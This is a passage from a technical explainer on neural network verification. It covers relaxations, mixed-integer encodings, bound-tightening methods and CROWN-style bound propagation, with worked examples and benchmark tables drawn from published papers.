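because z1 + z2 = 2·x1. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 - 3 = -0.5. This is better than the -1.5 from interval arithmetic, but the true minimum is 0.5, so the property remains unproven. The relaxed minimum occurs, for instance, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both binaries equal 0.75 and both units output 1.5. The real network outputs 1 from each unit at that input.

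The gap between the upper edge and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals -l·u/(u - l). This gap is 1 for bounds of -2 and 2, 0.5 for bounds of -1 and 1, and about 0.095 for bounds of -0.1 and 2. A neuron whose bounds barely cross zero therefore adds much less error than one with wide bounds on both sides.

For the SAT ReLU networks, the relaxation provides no useful information at the start of the search, so the solver has to branch before it can prove anything. With every input at 1/2, the two extra units for each input have z = 0 and bounds of -1/2 and 1/2, so each may output 1/4. The formula for t then gives zero, as if the input were 0 or 1. All the clause units also output 0 there, so this point is a valid counterexample in the relaxation for every SAT formula, including the unsatisfiable ones.

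The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU if z is the only input considered. But z is itself a weighted sum, and the triangle ignores which inputs produced it. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show how large this additional error can be. Take a unit that sums an even number η of inputs, each between -1 and 1. At the corner of the box where the inputs alternate between 1 and -1, the sum is 0 and the unit outputs 0. The triangle allows any output up to η/2 there, which is 50 for a hundred inputs. A corner is not an average of other points in the box, so the tightest convex relaxation over the inputs would allow only the true value, 0. The error can therefore grow with the width of the previous layer. (Anderson and colleagues also derived tighter formulations that remove it for a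 single neuron.)

### How the error grows with depth

Relaxation errors in one layer widen the neuron bounds in the next. Suppose the two-neuron example had a second hidden layer containing a unit with pre-activation z3 = h1 + h2 - 2.5. The true range of h1 + h2 is 0 to 2, so z3 lies between -2.5 and -0.5 and the unit is always off. But the relaxation allows h1 + h2 to reach 3, which raises the computed upper bound on z3 to 0.5. The unit is then treated as unstable and gets an unnecessary binary variable. Its triangle relaxation also allows outputs up to 0.5, and this error carries into the third layer.

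In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on 96 small classifiers of handwritten digits. For every neuron, they computed bounds once from the mixed-integer program for the preceding layers and once from its linear relaxation. The relative difference between the two started small but grew exponentially from layer to layer. Even on the last layer the two were usually close, but in the worst case, a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, the relaxed bound was twice the exact one. The real gap may be somewhat larger, because the solver was limited to one hour per bound, and when it did not finish they used the best bound it had proven.

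### The cost of the search

When the relaxation fails to prove the property, the solver has to branch, and k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k on/off patterns. Even the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified in seconds has 121 unstable neurons per image, which allow about 2.7 × 10³⁶ patterns. The solver must have examined only a tiny fraction of them.

A solver could avoid checking every activation pattern partly because a good bound closes a subproblem and all the patterns within it at once. Fixing one neuron can also settle others, so the solver never needs to branch on them, and *Learning to Split* (2025) describes this as a significant saving. Many patterns also do not occur for any input. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a straight line, and k lines divide the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k - 1)/2 regions. For 100 units, that is at most 5,051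 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units. Networks with few inputs benefit most from this.

The number of subproblems still tends to grow exponentially when the bounds are too weak to close them early. Each subproblem also takes a lot of computation, because its linear program covers every layer of the network, not only the neuron just split. The program has variables for the pre-activations and outputs and a coefficient for every connection. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights at every position in an image, so the program can have many more coefficients than the network has parameters. One of the competition's benchmarks is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

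Bunel and colleagues' verifier needed 1.81 seconds per subproblem for the small ACAS Xu networks. At that rate, a search with one million subproblems would take about three weeks on one processor. Mixed-integer solvers reduce the time by starting each new linear program from its parent's solution, and a server can give different subproblems to different processor cores. These methods speed up the search by a factor of tens, not thousands. A GPU is efficient when thousands of calculations follow the same sequence of steps, but each step of the simplex method depends on the one before it, and different subproblems take different sequences of steps.

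Faster methods can provide much of the precision of these linear programs with far less computation. On larger networks, Weng and colleagues' algorithms ran 33 to 14,000 times as fast as methods based on linear programming, and their certified radii were usually within about 10% of those from the slower methods, and always within 35%. According to Zhang and colleagues, verifiers that use bound propagation can be two to three orders of magnitude faster than an off-the-shelf solver, especially on large networks.

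Solving time depends on the tightness of the relaxation as well as the cost per subproblem. Zhang and colleagues also found hard instances on which the best GPU verifiers ran out of time but a general mixed-integer solver succeeded fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. They attribute this to cutting planes, extra constraints that such solvers add to tighten the relaxation. This advantage disappears on large networks because the solvers scale too poorly to supply the cutting planes, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) points out.

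### Measurements of width, depth and unstable neurons

Badilla and colleagues also ran full verification problems with Gurobi, using one network of each of four shapes, ten images per network, a perturbation of 0.18 per pixel and a limit of one hour. On the shallower networks, the solver came within 1% of the optimum even with the crudest neuron bounds. On the deepest ones, the results depended on the quality of the bounds, and the exact bounds, which take a lot of computation, gave the best results. The shapes differed in both width and depth, so the experiment does not fully separate their effects.

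Ladner and colleagues compared a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, with a version that differs mainly in being wider. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each combination of network, dataset and perturbation size, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

| Images | ε | Timeouts, CNN-7 | Timeouts, wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
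| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

The wider network produced more than twice as many timeouts in the first row, but the difference disappeared at the larger perturbation. Training probably explains part of this. The networks for ε = 8/255 classify only about 57% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with about 84% for those at 2/255, so more test images have an obvious counterexample at 8/255. Training networks to be certifiable at a large perturbation also probably makes the remaining images easier to bound.

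Difficulty also varies widely among networks of the same size. For the ACAS Xu networks, Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Difficulty also depends on the input set. The VGG-16 properties all use the same network, but they range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A larger input set can only widen the true range of each pre-activation, so it tends to leave more neurons unstable.

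The number of unstable neurons predicts solve time better than the total number of ReLUs, but not perfectly. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks that classify digits and share an architecture, and the one with more unstable neurons was much slower. But their largest CIFAR-10 network had the most unstable neurons and was still fairly quick to verify. Separately trained networks always differ in several ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of unstable neurons.

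### Making an equivalent network harder to verify

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by changing the stability of neurons without changing the function that the network computes. Their tool, ReluSplitter, takes a neuron that is always on, with a pre-activation z between l and u, and picks a number τ between those bounds. It then replaces the neuron with three others. In the simplest version these are

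- a = ReLU(z - τ),
- b = ReLU(τ - z),
- h = ReLU(a - b + τ).

For every z, a - b equals z - τ, so h still equals ReLU(z), and the network satisfies the same properties and has the same counterexamples as before. But a and b both switch at z = τ, so both are unstable. In Li and Nguyen's example, a neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), where x1 lies between 1 and 4 and x2 between 1 and 2, so its pre-activation lies between 3 and 7. With τ = 4.5, the pre-activations of the two new units range from -1.5 to 2.5 and from -2.5 to 1.5. The number of unstable neurons in the network rises from two to four, and the nominal number of patterns rises from 4 to 16.

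The replacement also makes the network larger, so Li and Nguyen built a control with the same added units and connections, but with parameters that create no additional instability. They selected problems that the verifiers could originally solve within one or two minutes, allowed three times as long for the modified versions, and took the median time over five random seeds. The table shows the average slowdown, where 0 means no change and 1 means verification took twice as long. MNIST FC contains fully connected digit classifiers, Oval21 contains convolutional networks, and SRI ResNet contains networks with shortcut connections.

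| Problems | Verifier | Slowdown, same-size control | Slowdown, ReluSplitter (mean) | Slowdown, ReluSplitter (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | -0.07 | -0.02 | 0.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| MNIST FC | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| MNIST FC | Marabou | -0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 |
| MNIST FC | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 |
| MNIST FC | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 |
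| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 |

In most rows, the additional size alone added little to the average time, while the additional instability increased it several-fold. This is good evidence that parameter count alone does not determine difficulty, since the control has the same structure and computes the same function. The main exception is α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet, where about half of the average slowdown also appeared in the control.

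The medians are much lower than the means because many of the selected problems were trivial. For these, loading the software and reading the files took most of the time, and additional branching hardly mattered. The averages for harder problems are probably too low because runs that timed out were counted as taking only the time limit. Li and Nguyen reran 55 of the timed-out problems from Oval21 and SRI ResNet with a 20-minute limit, and the verifiers solved only seven.

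All four verifiers solved the 41 original MNIST FC problems, but their results differed on the modified versions. NeuralSAT still solved all of them, while nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. Some of the added difficulty is artificial, because a and b are never both on, and a verifier that exploited this would face fewer cases than the nominal count. Ordinary training can also change the number of unstable neurons, and some training methods deliberately keep it low.

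## How do tighter neuron bounds make the program easier?

The neuron bounds l and u are constants in the big-M encoding, so a verifier has to compute them before the main solve. All valid bounds give the same exact minimum, but narrower ones tighten the relaxation and can remove binary variables. Computing the bounds sometimes takes longer than the main solve.

### A smaller triangle and fewer binaries

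In the two-neuron example, both pre-activations lie between -2 and 2, and the triangle relaxation proves that the margin is at least -0.5. Suppose the program used -10 and 10 instead. These bounds are valid, and the minimum of the mixed-integer program is still 0.5. But the upper edge of each triangle becomes h ≤ (z + 10)/2, and adding the two edges gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 10 = x1 + 10 ≤ 11.

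The relaxation now proves only that the margin is at least 2.5 - 11 = -8.5. For bounds of -M and M, the same calculation gives 1.5 - M, so raising M by 1 lowers the proven bound by 1. With M = 10,000, the constant that Cheng and colleagues first tried, the bound would be -9,998.5, which is almost useless, and the solver would have to rely entirely on branching.

Tighter bounds can also show that a neuron is stable. For example, a neuron in a second hidden layer with pre-activation z3 = h1 + h2 - 2.5 has a lower bound of -2.5 by any of three methods, but its upper bound depends on the method.

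| Method | Upper bound on z3 | Largest error of the triangle | Binary variable needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.5 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Linear program | 0.5 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Mixed-integer program | -0.5 | none | No |

The linear program reduces the triangle's error by more than half. Only the mixed-integer program proves that the neuron is always off, so the neuron no longer needs a binary variable.

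Bounds this precise take more computation to find. Here z3 equals -m, so proving that the neuron is off is the same problem as proving the original property. In general, finding a neuron's exact bound means solving a verification problem for the part of the network that feeds into it.

### Optimisation-based bound tightening

Optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT) is a standard technique in global optimisation. For a ReLU network it works as follows:

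1. Compute the bounds of the first hidden layer by interval arithmetic. If the input set is a box, these are already exact, because the inputs vary independently.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, build a program that contains all the layers before it, with the bounds already found as constants.
3. Minimise the neuron's pre-activation z to obtain l, and maximise it to obtain u.
4. If u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0, replace the ReLU with its linear form. Otherwise, encode it with the new bounds.
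5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each later layer.

The bounds of neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a computer with many cores can compute them in parallel, but it has to process the layers in order.

The programs in step 3 can keep their binary variables, which gives exact bounds, or relax them, which gives looser bounds from ordinary linear programs. Both versions require up to two optimisations for each neuron after the first hidden layer. The digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs has 1,668 such neurons, so a single image could need more than 3,300 optimisations. The mixed-integer version's worst-case time also grows exponentially with the number of binary variables in the earlier layers.

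However, a mixed-integer solver does not have to finish to give a usable bound. While it maximises z, it maintains a proven upper limit on the answer, which falls as the search proceeds. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can stop the solver at any time and use the current limit as u. Once the limit reaches zero, the neuron is off, and lowering the limit further would not change the encoding.

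A solver can also tighten bounds again during the search, since each split leaves a smaller problem. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for networks that take graphs as input in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*. Tightening both before and during the search let the open-source solver SCIP solve 266 more graph-classification problems. α,β-CROWN gained a similar ability in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

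### Progressive tightening

Tjeng and colleagues reduced the computation needed to bound neurons by trying fast methods first. For each neuron, their verifier computes an upper bound by interval arithmetic and stops if it is zero or less. It then computes a lower bound and stops if that is zero or more. It uses linear programming only for neurons that are still unstable. Loose bounds on a stable neuron don't affect the program, because the neuron's encoding doesn't contain them. The scheme can include any number of methods, ordered by how much computation they need, but in their experiments linear programming was the most demanding one allowed.

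They measured the effect by removing one feature of the verifier at a time. The test used the 4,804-ReLU digit classifier with pixel changes of up to 0.1. All times are averages per image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Main solve | Search nodes (mean) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
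| Bounds computed for all valid images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One symmetric constant per neuron | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Progressive tightening cut the total time by slightly more than half, from 7.77 to 3.52 seconds, and left the size of the search unchanged. Almost all the remaining time went into computing bounds. The main solve was short because the bounds were so tight that, on more than 95% of the images, the solver did not branch. Bounds on the output scores also ruled out an average of 6.6 of the nine rival classes before the main solve.

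The third version computed one set of bounds that holds for every image with valid pixel values, then reused it. Computing the set took 3,593 seconds, which the table leaves out. Reuse saved two seconds per image on bounds but made the main solve about 700 times as long. So a small input box helps mainly by making tight bounds possible. The symmetric version was probably so slow because the range from -M to M always contains zero, so no neuron counts as stable.

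These figures come from one network, whose training made it easy to certify. They show that progressive tightening saves time when computing the bounds takes most of the runtime, but not how much tightening is worthwhile for a harder network.

### When tightening pays for itself

Suppose a method needs T seconds to compute the bounds, and the main program then takes S seconds for each objective. If N objectives share the same input set, the total is T + N·S. A slower but tighter method B beats a faster method A when

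N > (T_B - T_A)/(S_A - S_B).

Sharing is common. The nine programs that compare the correct digit with its rivals, for example, all use the same neuron bounds.

Badilla and colleagues compared exact bounds, linear-program bounds and a very crude "naive" bound on their digit classifiers. The naive bound is the same for every neuron in a layer. It equals the largest upper bound in the previous layer times the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron, plus the largest absolute constant. For z3 this gives 2·2 + 2.5 = 6.5, so its range would be -6.5 to 6.5.

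With exact bounds, the solver solved the most problems to optimality. But when a gap of up to 1% counted as success, linear-program bounds did better overall, and they beat exact bounds on networks with two hidden layers of 800 units. Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so a small gap is usually enough. Badilla and colleagues recommend linear-program bounds as a rule of thumb, and suggest trying naive bounds in the first layers and exact ones in the deepest. They did not count the tightening time against the one-hour limit for the main solve, so the comparison favors exact bounds.

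### Rolling-horizon decomposition

Exact tightening becomes slow in deep layers because each program contains every layer before the neuron. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) limits each program to a window of a few layers. With a window of two, the program for a neuron in layer 4 contains only layers 3 and 4, and lets the outputs of layer 2 vary independently within their known bounds. The window then moves forward one layer at a time.

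The resulting bounds are valid, but they ignore any dependence that arises before the window. A program for z3 that left out the first layer would treat h1 and h2 as independent and return the interval bound of 1.5. On one difficult instance, a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as full OBBT did.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 85 competition problems for digit classifiers with 256 ReLUs per hidden layer. They stopped each optimisation after 30 seconds, or earlier if the neuron turned out to be stable, and then passed the complete program to Gurobi. The total time limit was 20 minutes. CROWN propagates bounds with linear functions, and α-CROWN improves those functions by gradient steps.

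| Source of bounds | Unstable neurons | Average width | Computing bounds | Main solve | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | 3.5 s | 709 s | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 3.5 s | 346 s | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 4.9 s | 341 s | 61 |
| Full OBBT | 102 | 12.9 | 121 s | 81 s | 79 |
| Rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | 90 s | 65 s | 80 |

Compared with α-CROWN, the rolling horizon removed more than 160 binary variables per problem and reduced the average total time from 346 to 155 seconds. It also solved, within five minutes, one instance that no complete verifier in the competition had solved. With unlimited time, full OBBT could never give looser bounds than a shorter window. The rolling horizon's bounds were slightly narrower on average here, probably because the 30-second limit interrupts large programs more often.

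The running times understate how much computation OBBT used, because both forms of it had 512 CPU threads while the bound-propagation methods ran on one GPU. Ninety seconds on 512 threads is up to 13 thread-hours per problem. With a short time budget, the bound-propagation methods also solved more problems, because OBBT was still computing bounds.

### Neural controllers

Tight bounds matter most when errors accumulate over many layers. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) studied networks that imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over a forecast. One task was to find how far the system's state could move in a given direction after four time steps. The program for this task contains four copies of the controller in sequence, joined by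 the system's linear equations.

They trained 100 controllers and allowed an hour for each main solve. Each controller has six hidden layers of 10 units, so the four copies together have 24 hidden layers. The table's relaxation gap is the distance between the relaxed and exact optima, and the solve times cover only the problems that every method solved.

| Source of bounds | Relaxation gap | Computing bounds | Main solve | Solved |
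|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| OBBT, one layer per window | 66,960% | 1.7 s | 809 s | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| OBBT, linear programs | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| OBBT, tighter linear programs | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| OBBT, mixed-integer programs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

For a single direction, exact bounds take the longest in total, even though the main solve is almost instant. But describing the set of reachable states requires several directions, and the same bounds can be reused for each. By the formula above, exact bounds take less total time than ordinary linear-program bounds from the third direction. For controllers with one hidden layer of 60 units, every method solved all 100 problems. The same calculation gives a break-even point of 12 directions for these controllers. Exact bounds also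 enclose the reachable states in the smallest possible box, which may already be enough to prove the controller safe.

Tightening the bounds helped much less in a second task, which measured the largest difference between the network's action and the original controller's. For the six-layer networks, the average solve time fell only from 1,238 seconds with interval bounds to 885 seconds with exact ones. Sosnin and Tsay conclude that most of the difficulty came from encoding the original controller, which the network's neuron bounds do not affect.

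### Exact encoding of only a few neurons

A bounding program can also keep binary variables for some neurons and relax the rest. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) use many small programs of this kind. To bound a neuron, their method first solves the linear relaxation and uses the solution to estimate how much each relaxed ReLU weakens the bound. It then gives binary variables only to the ReLUs with the largest estimates. The method needed about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier selection rule for the same accuracy.

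Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images and uses the small programs on the rest. They tested it on six image classifiers with 500 to 16,634 ReLUs, none of them trained to be easy to verify. With 2,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN alone left 20 to 58% of the images undecided. Hybrid MILP left 8 to 15% undecided and took an average of 46 to 417 seconds.

More time alone was not enough, even on the smallest of these networks, which has just 500 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN verified 33% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. A full mixed-integer program also verified 40%, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. Attacks had found failures on about 10% of the images, so both methods left about half undecided.

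### GPU bounds with a mixed-integer solver

α-CROWN + MIP computes all the neuron bounds on a GPU and then gives the full big-M program to a mixed-integer solver. Sosnin and Tsay note that when α-CROWN has fully converged, its bounds equal those of OBBT with the triangle relaxation. It can therefore replace thousands of linear programs, but it has the same limit as they do and could not lower the upper bound of z3 below 0.5. It may also converge slowly on very deep programs. For the six-layer controllers, it took 65 seconds, while the linear programs took 9.4.

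Zhang and colleagues introduced α-CROWN + MIP as a baseline for their work on cutting planes and compared it with verifiers that use bound propagation throughout the search. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN's 2021 competition entry on the first two sets of problems. On the others, the comparison is with β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method inside α,β-CROWN. All the networks except the one marked MNIST classify CIFAR-10 images.

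| Problems | Verified, α-CROWN + MIP | Verified, bound propagation | Mean time, α-CROWN + MIP | Mean time, bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21 | 15 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 301 s | 395 s |
| cifar10-resnet | 46 of 72 | 58 of 72 | 125 s | 100 s |
| CNN-A-Adv | 46.0% | 44.0% | 63 s | 5.8 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 48.5% | 46.0% | 16 s | 5.6 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 78 s | 5.9 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 32.5% | 41.5% | 231 s | 50 s |
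| CNN-B-Adv | 27.0% | 46.5% | 361 s | 32 s |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 52.5% | 54.0% | 130 s | 12 s |
| CNN-A-Adv (MNIST) | 56.5% | 70.5% | 224 s | 21 s |

The hybrid verified more than bound propagation on oval21 and on three of the smaller CNN-A networks, but usually took several times as long. It did clearly worse on the residual networks and on CNN-B-Adv. The bound-propagation results came from earlier publications, so different hardware and time limits may explain part of the gaps in time.

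Where the hybrid performs better, it searches far fewer branches. On one network from the older oval20 set, it explored an average of 8,523 branches, compared with 208,018 for β-CROWN, but β-CROWN was almost three times as fast, and both left 3% of the problems unsolved. The solver's own cutting planes account for much of the reduction in branches, so these results do not isolate the effect of tight neuron bounds.

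In tests by Zhao and colleagues on small, fully connected networks, Gurobi left 24 of 85 problems unsolved after 20 minutes with α-CROWN bounds, and five with the tighter rolling-horizon bounds. Zhang and colleagues had left several competition benchmarks out of their comparison because mixed-integer solvers could handle such networks directly, which was too optimistic for at least some of them.

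α-CROWN + MIP is the mixed-integer method that α,β-CROWN still applied to smaller networks in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier needs a Gurobi licence only for certain benchmarks.

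## How can bounds be computed on a GPU without a linear-program solver?

A verifier can bound a neuron or a margin with one backward pass through the network, using matrix products instead of a linear program. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method as CROWN. DeepPoly (Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, 2019) treats ReLUs in essentially the same way. A later refinement, α-CROWN, tunes the pass until its bound is about as tight as a linear program's, and sometimes tighter.

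### A backward pass through the two-neuron example

The pass starts at the margin and works toward the input. At every stage it keeps one linear expression that is never above the margin. In the example this starts as the margin itself:

m = 2.5 - h1 - h2.

Both ReLU outputs have the coefficient -1. Replacing h with something larger can only lower the expression, so the pass uses the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, h ≤ (z + 2)/2:

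m ≥ 2.5 - (z1 + 2)/2 - (z2 + 2)/2 = 0.5 - z1/2 - z2/2.

The next step substitutes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, which loses nothing:

m ≥ 0.5 - x1.

The right-hand side is smallest over the box at x1 = 1, so m ≥ -0.5. The triangle linear program gives the same bound, while interval arithmetic gives a looser bound of -1.5.

If a ReLU output h has a positive coefficient, the pass needs a line below the ReLU. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound h ≥ αz, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

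### The recursion in matrix form

For a network with L layers, let H_0 be the input x, and let layer k compute Z_k = W_k·H_(k-1) + b_k and then H_k = ReLU(Z_k). The last layer has no ReLU, and its single output is the margin m. The pass keeps a row vector A_k and a constant c such that m ≥ A_k·H_k + c.

1. Start with A_(L-1) = W_L and c = b_L.
2. For each ReLU in layer k, choose its lower line if its entry in A_k is positive or zero, and its upper line if the entry is negative. Put the slopes of these lines on the diagonal of a matrix D_k and their constants in a vector t_k.
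3. Add A_k·t_k + A_k·D_k·b_k to c, and set A_(k-1) = A_k·D_k·W_k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until m ≥ A_0·x + c.

The lines depend on the neuron bounds.

| Neuron | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Always off (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always on (l ≥ 0) | z | z |
| Unstable | αz | u(z - l)/(u - l) |

The full product is A_0 = W_L·D_(L-1)·W_(L-1) ⋯ D_1·W_1. In the example, A_1 = (-1, -1), both slopes are 1/2 and both constants are 1, so A_0 = (-1, 0) and c = 0.5.

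The last step minimises A_0·x + c over the input set. For a box with centre x⁰ and radius ε, the minimum sets each input to whichever end of its range makes its term smaller, which gives A_0·x⁰ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of A_0. For an l1 ball, the largest absolute entry replaces the sum. For an l2 ball, the Euclidean length of A_0 replaces the sum, so this step avoids the quadratic constraint that an l2 ball adds to the mixed-integer program.

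One backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as running the network once. But the lines in step 2 require bounds on every hidden neuron, which the verifier gets by running the same pass from each neuron, starting with the early layers. It can process a whole layer at once by giving A one row per neuron. With L layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total at O(L²n³) operations. Each neuron needs two bounds, and the pass for each bound covers half the network on average, so a network of 10,000 neurons needs roughly as much arithmetic as 10,000 ordinary runs.

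This is still fast compared with solving thousands of linear programs. On a network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, Zhang and colleagues needed 49 to 72 seconds on one CPU core to find a certified radius. The method also works for curved activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, as long as the curve can be bounded by one line above and one below. Where tanh is concave, for instance, a tangent lies above it and the chord between the endpoints of the input range lies below. Certifying networks with these activations took about 20% longer than certifying ReLU networks.

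### Choosing the slope of the lower line

An unstable neuron's bounds fix its upper line, but the lower line's slope, α, is free. Weng and colleagues' earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. CROWN chooses α to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (1 - α)u²/2 on the positive side plus α·l²/2 on the negative side. This total is linear in α, so an endpoint is always optimal. CROWN therefore sets α = 1 if u ≥ -l and α = 0 otherwise. On large ReLU networks, this change raised the certified radii by 19 to 26% and roughly doubled the running time.

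A small area does not guarantee a good bound. For the neuron z3 = h1 + h2 - 2.5 in a second hidden layer, the rule sets α = 1 for both ReLUs and gives z3 ≥ 2·x1 - 2.5 ≥ -4.5. Setting α = 0 gives the exact bound, -2.5, which plain interval arithmetic also finds. To handle such cases, a verifier can also compute the interval bound and keep the better of the two.

Sometimes neither endpoint works. Let z = x1 + x2, and let a shortcut connection carry z past the ReLU so that the output is

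y = 2·ReLU(z) - z.

This is the absolute value of z, so its minimum is 0. The backward pass gives y ≥ 2αz - z = (2α - 1)z, and since z ranges over [-2, 2], the bound is -2·|2α - 1|. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give -2, while α = 1/2 gives the exact minimum, 0. The area is the same for every α here, so the area rule does not single out α = 1/2.

Xu and colleagues' α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient steps, much as training improves a network's weights. In this example, the bound at α = 0 rises at a rate of 4 per unit of α. A gradient step with step size 0.1 therefore moves α to 0.4 and raises the bound from -2 to -0.4. The next step overshoots to 0.8, where the bound is -1.2, so the optimiser should keep the best bound found so far. After each step, it moves any α outside [0, 1] back to the nearest endpoint. Every α in that range gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop after any step.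 Xu and colleagues took 100 steps for the first bound on a problem and 10 for each subproblem in the search.

The gradients come from auto_LiRPA, a library that an overlapping team released in 2020. It takes a network as a graph of operations, stores a rule for bounding each type of operation, and assembles the backward pass automatically. The same code can therefore handle transformers and networks with shortcut connections. Because the library is built on ordinary machine-learning software, automatic differentiation gives the gradient with respect to every α.

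Other activation functions need their own range of slopes. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, applied α-CROWN to a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. Its units are leaky ReLUs with a learned slope for negative inputs, which changes the permitted values of α. Even with α tuned, the bound on the mean pixel error for the largest decoder was above 1, which is useless when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It fell to 0.08 only after the network was trained in a way that limited how sharply its output can change.

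### The connection with linear-program duality

Every linear program that minimises an objective has a dual problem, which is to find the best provable lower bound on that objective. The dual assigns each constraint a multiplier, which must be non-negative if the constraint is an inequality. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives a lower bound on the objective, and the best multipliers give the exact minimum.

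The backward pass constructs a proof of this kind for the triangle relaxation. If a ReLU output has the coefficient -p, the upper edge gets the multiplier p. If the coefficient is +p, the pass divides p between the two lower edges, giving αp to h ≥ z and (1 - α)p to h ≥ 0. Together these give p·h ≥ αp·z, so choosing α amounts to choosing dual multipliers. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that CROWN, Fast-Lin and several related methods are quick, fixed ways of setting these multipliers, and proved that the best multipliers reach the minimum of the relaxation. With the neuron bounds held fixed, α-CROWN can therefore match the bound from the triangle linear program but cannot give a tighter one.

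Gradient steps can also tighten the neuron bounds along with the margin, however, because those bounds come from backward passes with slopes of their own. A linear program cannot do this because l and u are constants in it, and making them variables would make the constraints nonlinear.

Adding a second ReLU, h′ = ReLU(y), to the last example and taking the margin as m = y - h′ + 0.5 shows the difference. Since y is never negative, h′ equals y and the margin is 0.5 everywhere. With α = 0 or 1 in the first layer, the bounds on y are -2 and 2, so the second ReLU counts as unstable and its upper line is h′ ≤ (y + 2)/2. The margin is then at least y/2 - 0.5.

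| Method | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| α = 0 or 1 throughout | -1.5 |
| α tuned for the margin only | -0.5 |
| Triangle linear program with the same neuron bounds | -0.5 |
| α tuned for the bounds on y as well | 0.5 |

Tuning α for y raises the lower bound on y to 0. The second ReLU is then always on, and the bound on the margin becomes exact, at 0.5. A linear program rebuilt with the new neuron bounds would also return 0.5.

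Xu and colleagues observed the same pattern on a real problem. A linear program built with CROWN's neuron bounds was much tighter than CROWN itself, but α-CROWN became tighter than that linear program as the gradient steps improved the neuron bounds. A second linear program, built with the improved bounds, was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

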